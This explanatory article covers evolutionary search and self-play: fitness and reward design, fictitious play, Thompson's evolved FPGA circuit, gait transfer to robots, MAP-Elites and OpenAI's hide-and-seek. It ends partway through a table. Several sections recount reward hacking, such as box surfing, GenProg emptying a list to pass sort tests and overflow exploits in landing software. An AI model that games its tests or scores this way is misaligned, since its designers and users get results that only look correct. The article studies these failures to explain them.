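# Evolutionary search and self-play: how selected behaviours transfer between agents and to robots, and why they are hard to predict

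## How evolution and self-play select behaviour, and what it means to transfer it

Evolutionary search and self-play produce behaviour for robots and software agents without anyone writing it by hand. In both, a computer generates variants of a controller, scores them on a task or in contests with one another, keeps the best and builds the next variants from them. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit the evolutionary version to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that machines able to learn would be too hard to design directly and might instead come from mutation and selective reproduction. Researchers first evolved behaviours for autonomous robots in the early 1990s. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. According to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play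 Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, this has led to strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

Engineers usually move a winning controller out of the setting where it was selected. They may copy it into other agents, run it against new opponents, or load it onto a physical robot. Selection scored the behaviour only in the original setting, so engineers have to test whether it still works in the new one.

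### Policies, rewards and fitness

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. It is usually a neural network, which one can picture as a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Two agents whose networks have the same structure but different weights may behave completely differently.

In *reinforcement learning*, the agent acts and receives numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm then shifts the weights so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A person decides what earns reward. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained simulated drones with nets to catch a fleeing drone. The pursuers earn 10 points for a catch. The penalty is 30 points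 for a crash or a flight out of bounds, and 10 for a collision between two pursuers. For every time step without a catch, the pursuers lose 0.04 points and the evader gains 0.04. Training ran for ten billion simulated steps and took about five and a half hours on one machine, and this speed largely explains why so much of this work happens in simulators.

Evolutionary algorithms use a *fitness function* to score variants and decide which survive. For a legged robot, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) suggests using the distance it walks before it falls. Fitness is a single score for a whole individual, and the algorithm uses it only to decide whether that individual has offspring. Reinforcement learning instead usually gives an agent reward step by step and uses it to adjust that agent's weights.

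Both kinds of score are open to *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. In a mild case reported by Gavin and Bronz, the pursuers kept away from the arena's edges, so the evader learned to fly along the walls. To fix this, they added a penalty for entering a strip beside each wall. Lehman and colleagues collected many such stories from researchers in digital evolution and published 32 of the 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. The collection shows that the problem takes many forms, but not how often it occurs, because the stories were chosen as favourites.

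### The evolutionary loop

Lehman and colleagues say that any evolving system, in cells or in software, requires replication, variation and selection. Floreano and Keller describe a maze experiment that shows how these work together. The robot is small and round, with two wheels and eight distance sensors, six on one side and two on the other. Its genome, a string of bits, sets the strength of each connection between the sensors and the wheels.

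1. Vary. A population starts with 80 random genomes, so the first robots behave at random too. In later rounds the variety comes from mutation, which alters the genome here and there, and from crossover, which mixes the genomes of two parents.
2. Score. Each genome controls a robot in the maze, and the fitness function measures how efficiently the robot gets around.
3. Select. The algorithm takes the genomes with the highest fitness as parents and drops the others.
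4. Inherit. The offspring receive their parents' genomes with fresh mutations and go back to step 2.

Within 100 generations, most robots drove through the maze without collisions. They also did two things that nobody had specified. The best of them drove with the six-sensor side in front, because robots that led with the two-sensor side hit corners and left fewer descendants. They also settled at about half their top speed and stayed there for another 100 generations. The sensors refreshed only every 300 milliseconds, and the robots hit walls when the experimenters forced them to go faster. Selection had fitted the controller to this body, including its slow sensors, so there is no reason to expect the same speed to suit a robot with different sensors.

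Evolution and reinforcement learning can be combined. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) describes a system in which every individual first trains by reinforcement learning for 1,000 episodes. Its fitness is its average reward over 100 fresh episodes. The top 10 per cent, 15 individuals, become parents, and the cycle runs for 400 generations. Offspring inherit the weights their parent had before training, so each generation has to learn afresh. In population-based training, a related method, weak agents instead copy the learned weights of strong ones. When programs are being evolved, a language model can propose changes instead of leaving them to chance. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose and code.

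### Self-play, and why beating yesterday's self may mean nothing

In the maze, the test stays the same from one generation to the next, but when a robot's score depends on beating an opponent, the test can change because the opponent may be evolving too. Floreano and Keller describe populations of 80 predator robots and 80 prey robots, with each robot tested against the best opponents of the previous five generations. The experimenters ran ten replicates of 100 generations in simulation and three of 25 generations on real robots. In both, pursuit and evasion strategies appeared, gave way to counter-strategies and later returned in altered form. In one simulated run, the predators became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls, since they nearly always made the catch before they could hit one. This loss barely affected their scores, but it would have shown in a slower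 chase.

Self-play puts a single agent in this position. In its simplest form, each new version trains against the one just before it. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that this assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds where one rating per player predicts who beats whom, as chess ratings roughly do, but fails where strategies beat each other in a circle. They prove that any game of the kind they study splits into a part that follows ratings and a part that is purely cyclic, and they note that few games consist of one part alone.

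Rock-paper-scissors is about as cyclic as a game can be. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The *best response* to an opponent is the strategy with the highest payoff against that opponent, so the best response to rock is paper. If an agent starts with rock and each new version plays the best response to the last, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Every version beats its predecessor in every game, which would look like unbroken progress on a training chart, but version 3,001 plays exactly as version 1 did.

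What would count as getting better here? Game theory's usual answer is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors both players choose each sign at random one third of the time. *Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of this. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define it for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

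exploitability of a strategy = value of the game − worst payoff the strategy can receive

The value of the game is what a player gets when both sides play the equilibrium, here 0. An agent that always plays rock loses every game to paper, so its worst payoff is −1 and its exploitability is 1, the maximum. If an agent plays rock half the time and the other signs a quarter each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4, so the agent's exploitability is 1/4. At the equilibrium of one third each, no opponent gains anything on average, so exploitability is 0. Exploitability measures only the worst case, and the equilibrium player still only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

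### Fictitious play

In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown published in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, rather than to the opponent's latest strategy. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact sequence for rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock and settle ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on. After four rounds, each player's record holds one rock and three papers. Against that record, paper would score +1 (one win, three draws) and scissors would score +2 (three wins, one loss), so both players switch to scissors in round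 5. Wang's formula for the counts gives the following picture.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.222 |
| 900 | 280 | 300 | 320 | 0.022 |
| 90,000 | 29,800 | 30,000 | 30,200 | 0.002 |

The shares approach one third each slowly, and it takes a hundred times as many rounds to cut the exploitability by a factor of ten. Convergence is even slower in a game Wang constructs with ten actions per player, where the same reduction takes roughly a thousand times as many rounds. Cloud and colleagues speed up convergence by having each player anticipate the opponent's next reply and allow for it. In rock-paper-scissors, their version needs only about ten times as many rounds for the same reduction.

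Only the average settles down. The moves keep changing, and the runs of a single sign keep getting longer. Someone who stopped the process after 90,000 rounds and took the latest strategy would have a player that always plays the same sign, with exploitability 1. Using the average requires the whole history. Before each game, one draws a past policy at random and plays it to the end, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. So it matters a good deal whether an engineer copies the latest strategy or the average out of a training run.

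Nobody can compute an exact best response in any but small games, so researchers approximate one with reinforcement learning and use a pool of frozen past versions in place of the average opponent. Gavin and Bronz had their drones fly half of all episodes against the opponent's latest policy and half against older ones, favouring those that were hardest to beat. A *league* adds opponents that train to specialise to such a pool.

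Methods other than averaging over the past can also stop cycling, and may do it better. Rudolph and colleagues compared learning algorithms over 7,000 training runs in five games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. Methods built on fictitious play and similar ideas did no better than properly tuned simpler algorithms that keep some randomness in the policy and limit the size of each update. This is strong evidence that fictitious play isn't necessary, though the evidence is weaker for games as large as StarCraft, where nobody can calculate exploitability exactly.

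### Three things people mean by transfer

A behaviour can transfer to another agent, to new opponents or partners, or to a physical robot, and success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A policy copied without error onto a second robot may still lose to an unfamiliar opponent, and a policy that competes well against every opponent in a simulator may fall over on a real floor.

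In all of these cases the hardest version is *zero-shot transfer*, which means using a trained policy in a new setting without further training. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents in contests such as pushing an opponent out of a ring, and each agent learned five or six motor skills. People then steered an agent through a maze, for which it had never trained, by choosing which skills to trigger. The skills therefore transferred zero-shot, but a human supplied the plan for using them.

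Transfer to another agent is the easiest kind to carry out. If the two networks have the same structure, engineers can copy the weights, and the second agent then computes exactly what the first did. If the structures differ, they use *distillation*, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network by training on the teacher's responses to a large set of situations. Distillation can transfer a large policy's behaviour to a network small enough for a robot's onboard computer. The student may act differently from the teacher in situations outside the training set, so agreement on that set is weak evidence that the behaviour transferred. A convincing test compares the actions and scores of both networks in situations the student has not seen, since two policies can earn the same score through different actions.

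When an agent is transferred to new partners or opponents, its weights stay fixed and the other players change. A good score against its own past versions is weak evidence that it will transfer, because those versions share its history and probably its blind spots. Rho and colleagues also tested their finished policy against people in the ring contest. Four people played five games each and won two of the twenty. That is encouraging, but five games gave each person little chance to study the policy's habits. A more demanding test for a competitive agent is to train an opponent solely to beat it. This estimates the agent's exploitability, and the estimate can only err on the low side, since a better attacker may exist. The corresponding test for a cooperative agent is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs, followed by play with people.

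Moving a policy from a simulator to a robot introduces the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulator and the physical world that makes the policy behave differently in each. For example, a walking policy trained on a simulated floor with perfect grip may slip on linoleum. The standard countermeasure is *domain randomisation*, in which engineers vary the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy cannot depend on one setting. They might change the floor friction and body weight for each episode, for example. This helps only with the parameters they thought to vary.

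Showing that a policy transfers from simulation to a robot requires running it on the robot without retraining, measuring the same quantity as in the simulator, repeating the trial often enough to see the failures, and reporting both results. Floreano and Keller state that, in the experiments they describe, evolved controllers behaved the same way on real robots as in simulation. Those experiments used simple networks and mostly small wheeled robots. Floreano and Keller also chose studies that involved real robots at least in part, so a design that never got beyond the simulator would not be included. Gavin and Bronz give each simulated drone the positions and velocities of the others directly and leave target detection to later work. Their catch rates therefore describe performance in the simulator, and a drone that has to find its target with a camera has a harder task.

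## An evolved circuit and a walking robot

One way to avoid the reality gap is to score every candidate on real hardware instead of in a simulator. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, did this with electronic circuits in the mid-1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a reconfigurable chip. The circuit worked, but it depended on physical properties of that chip that no designer would have used.

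### Evolving a circuit on the chip

The chip was a *field-programmable gate array*, a grid of small logic cells that software can reconfigure. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid. Each cell's settings determined which neighbours supplied its inputs, which logical operation it performed and which signals it passed on. The genome was a string of 1,800 bits that described the whole corner.

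The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Ideally the output would stay at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally add a clock or a timing component to measure the period of the input, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, so the hundred cells had to distinguish periods about 100,000 times longer than their delays. Thompson writes that many people thought this was impossible.

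To score a genome, the system loaded it onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. A measuring circuit added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the score was

fitness = | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

A circuit therefore scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the tones, in either direction. The constants k₁ and k₂ were nearly equal, at about 1/30,731 and 1/30,528. Thompson chose them so that a circuit that just connected its input to its output would score zero. When he set both to 1, small measurement effects gave these useless circuits a positive score, and evolution got stuck on them. He had also tried a score based only on whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1. That failed too, and he concluded that the score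 has to reward very small improvements.

The population held 50 genomes. The algorithm copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and produced the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, giving each new genome an average of 2.7 mutations. The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 2,800, the only visible defect was a rapid flicker during the 10 kHz tone, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. The run took two to three weeks, almost all of it spent playing five seconds of tones to each candidate.

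To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson froze cells at constant values and released any whose freezing lowered the score. This left 32 cells that he could not freeze. Some of them had no chain of connections to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggests that they acted through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours, but he did not establish which. Digital designers try to keep such effects out of their circuits. Selection, however, depended only on the measured output, so a stray electrical effect that improved the output was as useful as a proper connection. Lehman and colleagues document other experiments in which evolution exploited unknown hardware and software faults.

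### Moving the circuit

A circuit that uses stray effects might fail on another chip of the same model, because no two chips have exactly the same delays and capacitances. Thompson raised this worry but did not test a second chip. Instead, he loaded the final population onto a different 10 × 10 region of the original chip. The fittest genome from the first region lost about 7 per cent of its score, while another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect. Another 100 generations of evolution in the new region restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the first region, the best genome again got worse and a different one worked perfectly.

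The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within five degrees of about 31 °C, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At each temperature, the output for one of the tones flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which changes with temperature.

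These results show that the circuit depended on one piece of silicon, though fairly mildly. The score averages voltages, so a brief flicker lowers it, and a 7 per cent drop does not mean that the circuit mistook 7 per cent of the tones. The population also transferred better than its best genome, because it still contained variants that suited the new region, which would have been lost if only the best genome had been kept.

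Thompson proposed scoring each genome on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only designs that tolerate these differences would score well. This is domain randomisation, but it varies real hardware instead of simulator settings. He thought there was good reason to expect it to work but was not certain, because no test could cover every combination of conditions.

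### Gaits that work only in the simulator

Testing every candidate on real hardware is practical when a test takes five seconds and cannot damage the chip. Legged robots take longer to test, and they wear out, so researchers usually evolve their gaits in simulation. The evolved gaits can then rely on the simulator's errors, much as Thompson's circuit relied on stray effects in the chip.

In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) measured how much performance evolved gaits lost when transferred from simulation to a robot. The four-legged robot had eight motors, and two adjustable numbers determined its gait. Fitness was the distance it covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation and 411 mm on the robot. The standard deviation on the robot was 425 mm, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

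With only two numbers to vary, the researchers could map the whole range of gaits, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator. The simulator showed four regions of high fitness. The robot seemed to have one, which overlapped with only one of the simulator's four. The simulator was least accurate for gaits in which the feet slip or the body is often off balance. Inside the overlap, many gaits covered more than 900 mm both in simulation and on the robot, and the movements looked alike.

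So the simulator was reliable for some gaits, and the researchers' *transferability approach* aims to identify them. Evolution favours gaits that cover more distance in simulation and whose paths on the robot are predicted to match their simulated paths more closely. Every 20 generations, the robot performs the gait that differs most from the rest of the population, and the researchers use the mismatch to improve the prediction. At the end, they choose the gait that covers the most distance in simulation among those whose predicted match is good enough.

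Mouret and colleagues argue that it is easier to learn to predict the simulator's mistakes than to predict the robot's speed directly. For example, simulated robots sometimes bounce unrealistically high when they hit the ground, and a simple limit on body height would exclude all such gaits. To predict speed from a handful of trials, the algorithm would have to relearn much of the physics that the simulator already contains.

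With about ten robot trials per run, this approach found gaits that covered nearly the same distance on the robot as in simulation. These gaits also covered more distance on the robot than those from any of the alternatives, including evolution directly on the robot with 20 trials. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) cites a solution found this way that walked 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m in reality. The approach gives up some performance, since it did not find the best possible gait on the four-legged robot, which covered about 1,500 mm. The task was also easy, with two parameters and many good solutions. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, points out that the model's accuracy still limits the design process. If the simulator misjudges a whole family of good gaits, the search will avoid them.

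### MAP-Elites: keeping the best of every type

The transferability approach produces one gait for an intact robot, and that gait may be useless once a leg breaks. Cully, Clune and colleagues instead gave a six-legged robot thousands of gaits to choose from (*Robots that can adapt like animals*, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015). The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait.

They built the collection with an algorithm called *MAP-Elites*, short for "multi-dimensional archive of phenotypic elites". The user first decides how to sort behaviours into types. Here the type of a gait was the share of time that each leg spent on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Six legs with five possible values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 types, which one can picture as the cells of a grid. A gait that barely uses the middle left leg belongs in a different cell from one that uses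 all six legs equally. The algorithm then fills the grid as follows:

1. It generates 400 random controllers, simulates each for five seconds, and records how far the robot walks and which cell the gait belongs in.
2. It puts each controller in its cell if the cell is empty or if the newcomer walks farther than the current occupant. Each cell holds only one controller.
3. It picks an occupant at random, with equal chances for all, and copies it with mutations. Each of the 36 numbers has a 5 per cent chance of changing.
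4. It simulates the copy and applies the rule from step 2 to whichever cell the copy belongs in, which may not be its parent's. Then it returns to step 3.

In this search, a slow gait survives and can have offspring as long as it is the best of its type, whereas in the usual evolutionary search, fast gaits would soon displace it. Researchers call this approach *quality-diversity search* because it looks for many different solutions that are each good of their kind. Developers of coding agents have since kept archives of varied agents for similar reasons.

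The variety also helps the search. A good gait of one type is often only a few mutations away from a good gait of another, so improvements spread across the grid. Cully and colleagues compared MAP-Elites with random sampling over 20 million simulated trials. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells, or 83 per cent of the grid, with gaits that averaged 0.22 m/s. Random sampling filled about 8,600 cells with gaits that averaged 0.06 m/s. The fastest gait reached 0.40 m/s with MAP-Elites and 0.21 m/s with random sampling. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), the paper devoted to the algorithm, warns against drawing firm conclusions from its preliminary data.

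Each map used in the robot experiments took 40 million simulated trials and about two weeks to compute on a 16-core computer. A map has to be computed only once for each robot design.

### How the damaged robot uses its repertoire

Every gait in the repertoire came from a simulation of an intact robot on flat ground. Nobody simulated a broken leg, and the robot had no sensors to diagnose one. When its speed drops, the robot takes the simulated speeds as first guesses, tries a promising gait and corrects the guesses by the result. After a single test, the correction is approximately

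new prediction for a gait = its simulated speed + similarity × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

The similarity is 1 for the tested gait and falls towards 0 for gaits that use the legs very differently. After several tests, a statistical model called a *Gaussian process* combines all the errors in much the same way and tracks how uncertain each prediction remains.

Suppose the map predicts 0.40 m/s for gait A, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10, so the prediction was 0.30 too high. Gait B differs from A only in that one leg spends an extra quarter of the time on the ground. Under the settings Cully and colleagues used, its similarity to A is about 0.75, so its prediction falls from 0.38 to about 0.15 without a test. Gait C uses the legs quite differently, so its prediction of 0.33 barely changes, and the robot tries it next. After one bad result, the robot thus avoids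 a whole family of gaits, such as those that put weight on the missing leg.

For each test, the robot picks the gait with the highest predicted speed after adding a small bonus for uncertainty. It stops when it finds a gait whose measured speed is at least 90 per cent of the best remaining prediction, or after 20 tests. Only 2 of 240 runs reached the 20-test limit.

Thompson's circuit had no comparable way to adjust when its surroundings changed, and only further evolution could repair it. Cully and colleagues assumed that the simulated scores would be wrong on a damaged robot, so their method uses the simulator only to identify gaits worth trying and chooses among them using the robot's own measurements.

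The experiments on the physical robot covered six conditions, each with eight independently generated maps and five runs per map. They included, for comparison, a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait after adaptation, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
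| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the median run took 8 trials and 66 seconds. Cully and colleagues report recovery in less than two minutes, which most runs achieved, but the 95th percentile was 134 seconds. The intact robot needed 3 trials and 24 seconds to find a gait faster than the hand-designed one.

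The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline after damage because it cannot adapt. A better comparison comes from a simulated experiment in which the researchers removed each leg in turn and switched off parts of the method. After 17 trials, the full method reached a median of 0.26 m/s. Trying gaits from the map at random reached 0.21 m/s, and using the same statistical search on the map without the simulated speeds as first guesses reached 0.20 m/s. Without the map, the search over all 36 numbers reached only 0.04 m/s, and no more than 0.08 m/s after 150 trials. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a varied stock of good gaits, and the simulated speeds added a further gain.

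The method can only find behaviours that are in the repertoire. Cully and colleagues also tested a robotic arm with eight joints, which had to drop a ball into a bin, under 14 kinds of damage. It succeeded in every run for 12 of them, but in only 60 and 80 per cent of runs for the other two, because the repertoire lacked the movements that would have worked. The researchers attribute this to sorting the arm's behaviours only by the gripper's final position, which ignored other differences between movements. The choice of sorting measures mattered less for the walking robot. In simulation, even six measures picked at random from a list of 63 gave similar results.

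### Learning the repertoire on the robot

Later work has tried to remove the simulator and the hand-chosen types. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged Unitree A1 robot for five hours in the real world with a method called URSA. The system uses the robot's experience to train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen next, and trains the policy inside this model. A second network compresses joint angles and body height into two numbers, which replace the hand-chosen types. People still had to define which postures were safe and bring the robot back when it left its training area.

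After damage, the A1 used the trial-and-error search of Cully and colleagues to choose from its new repertoire. URSA did better than the comparison methods in three of five damage cases on the real robot and in five of nine in simulation. Each case on the real robot was run twice, so those results show that the approach is feasible but give little evidence of how reliable it is. When a whole leg failed in simulation, a comparison method with only eight gaits, all close to the best possible, did better than URSA.

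Grillotti and colleagues trace this weakness partly to their use of a single network for all the gaits. MAP-Elites, by contrast, stored a separate set of 36 numbers in each cell. Many of the network's gaits rely on the same legs, so one injury can spoil them together. A repertoire can be large and look varied but still lack the gait that a particular injury requires. As with the robotic arm, damaging the robot shows whether its repertoire varies in the right way.

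Two papers from October 2026 address other weaknesses. The six-legged robot tested each gait for five seconds and kept the one with the highest measured speed, which favours gaits that happened to have a good run. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) instead takes account of how a gait is likely to behave over repeated use. It also measures the final gait in a separate period of walking, so a lucky trial can't count as a recovery.

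To avoid the work of preparing a repertoire for every robot design, *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) sets a benchmark in which a damaged soft robot with an unfamiliar body gets nine trials and no stored behaviours. Each body's score is the worse of its results under two kinds of damage, and the final test uses 75 new bodies that the researchers set aside before evaluating any damage. Both rules make it hard to report only favourable cases. The bodies are simulated, so nobody yet knows whether methods that do well on the benchmark would also help a physical robot recover.

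## Hide-and-seek: simulator loopholes and skills carried to other tasks

In hide-and-seek, each team competes against another team that is also learning, whereas the walking robots faced fixed tests. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), most of them at OpenAI, used the game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* to see how much behaviour could arise from competition alone. Their simulated players went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy, one of which depended on a way of moving that is impossible outside the simulator.

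### The game

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers, in an area 18 metres square with randomly placed walls and rooms. There are two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes, at least three of them elongated. A player can move, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Players see what is in a 135-degree cone in front of them unless something blocks the view, and 30 distance sensors cover the rest of their surroundings.

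A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare, and neither team earns points during this period. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders get +1 point if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. A player that strays too far outside the area loses 10 points. Neither team earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

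Baker and colleagues trained the players by reinforcement learning and self-play. All players used the same policy network, but each acted on its own observations. During training, a second network with access to the whole scene estimated how well the game was going for each player. When they restricted this network to what the player could see, the players got no further than the third of the six stages with the same amount of computation.

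| Games played so far | Team | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to form a shelter |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in over the wall |
| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building |
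| About 380 million | Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Lock the spare boxes as well before building |

These counts are approximate. In a separate measurement of training speed, the players needed 132 million games and 34 hours to learn to lock the ramps away.

### How each team sets the other's task

An *autocurriculum* is a sequence of tasks that competing agents create for each other as they learn. In hide-and-seek, the rules and rewards stayed the same, but the behaviour that earned one team points changed whenever the other team learned a new strategy.

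The ramps show how this works. While the hiders are in the open, a seeker gains nothing by moving a ramp. Once the hiders have a locked shelter, a seeker that waits outside loses a point in each of the 144 scored steps. If it uses a ramp to climb in with 100 steps left and keeps a hider in view, it finishes with +56 instead of −144. The ramp is now worth 200 points, although nobody has changed the reward. Hiders gain nothing from locking ramps until seekers start to use them.

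Each new strategy also kept most of the earlier behaviour. Hiders that locked the ramps still built shelters, so training did not simply cycle through the same strategies, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. However, Baker and colleagues did not measure exploitability. They expect no more than these six stages from the game in its present form, but they had earlier expected it to end with the locked ramps, and the last two stages surprised them.

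Reward is a poor measure of progress in such a game because one team's gain is the other's loss. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all. The researchers therefore also measured how far the players moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

Competition alone was not enough to produce all six stages. With random walls, even games of one hider against one seeker reached all six. Without walls, games with one to three players a side reached four stages, while one-on-one games reached only two, and their hiders used boxes as movable shields. Training also depended on scale, and failed when the researchers cut the experience behind each update to a quarter of the normal amount.

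### Riding on boxes

The simulator lets a player move by applying a force to its own body, even when the player isn't touching the ground. Grabbing a box ties it to the player, so a seeker standing on a box can grab it, push itself forward and take the box along. Baker and colleagues call this *box surfing*. A person standing on a real crate can't do this, because their feet push the crate backwards as hard as the crate pushes them forwards.

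Hiders also learned to run out of the play area behind boxes, and both hiders and seekers exploited small errors in the simulated physics. The reward depends on who can see whom, not on how a seeker reached its position, so the learning algorithm reinforces an impossible ride just as it reinforces a climb up a ramp. To rule out a trick, the designers have to think of it first and then change the simulator or add a penalty, like the one for leaving the area. Designers of simulated traffic face the same problem.

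A strategy can also defeat the designers' purpose without breaking any law of physics. In one variant of the game, seekers earned points by collecting food and hiders lost the same number. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers could not yet move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes, which worked very well under the scoring rules.

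*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) suggests that rewarding the right behaviour directly may not help. The researchers trained simulated bodies in contests that included sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Early in training, the players received small rewards for basic skills such as standing and moving towards the ball. The researchers then phased these out so that only the result of the contest counted, but kept them for some players as a comparison. The wrestlers who kept the small rewards just stood up and moved to the centre of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Players trained mainly on the result beat them by a clear margin. Rewarding only the outcome allows exploits such as box surfing, but it also allows players to develop useful skills, such as building shelters and kicking well,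 that nobody had to describe in advance.

### Similar loopholes in evolutionary search

Evolutionary search has the same problem, because a fitness function also scores only what it measures. Lehman and colleagues include several cases in their collection of anecdotes.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them on their average speed over ground during ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve legs or snake-like movement, but the first creatures were tall, stiff towers that gained speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began. Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and scored the greatest height that their centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then scored how far the creature's lowest block rose from the ground instead, and creatures evolved with a heavy head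 on a long pole. They toppled head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which earned scores almost ten times higher than before.

Software tests have similar gaps. GenProg, an evolutionary program, repairs faulty code by breeding versions that pass more tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because it contains nothing out of order.

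Other loopholes came from errors in simulators. One simulator of soft robots saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution produced tiny robots whose lowest cells sank into the floor between one step and the next. The simulator pushed the cells back out, and the energy from these pushes let the robots vibrate across the ground. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring it higher when it put less force on the aircraft and pilot. Programs with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing.

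On a real carrier, that software would have torn the aircraft apart. A behaviour that relies on a simulator's error will fail on any real machine because the error, unlike the stray effects in Thompson's circuit, does not physically exist.

Lehman and colleagues believe that a mismatch between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users. Their collection is a set of favourites, so it does not show how often this happens. Baker and colleagues do not report how often their players exploited the simulator's physics.

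### Testing hide-and-seek players on other tasks

Box surfing cannot transfer to a physical robot, but players in the same simulator might still have learned generally useful skills, such as navigating or building with boxes. Baker and colleagues checked this with five single-player tests that used the same bodies and objects as the game. In four of the tests, they replaced the trained network's last layer and trained the network further on the new task. In the counting test, they left the policy unchanged and trained a small add-on to read the answer from the policy's memory. Because all five tests involved new training, none measured zero-shot transfer.

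"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" compared the hide-and-seek players with a network that had no previous training and with one previously trained on a curiosity reward, which an agent receives for reaching situations it has rarely seen.

| Test | Task | Result for hide-and-seek players |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
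| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the player has to discover | Slightly better than both |
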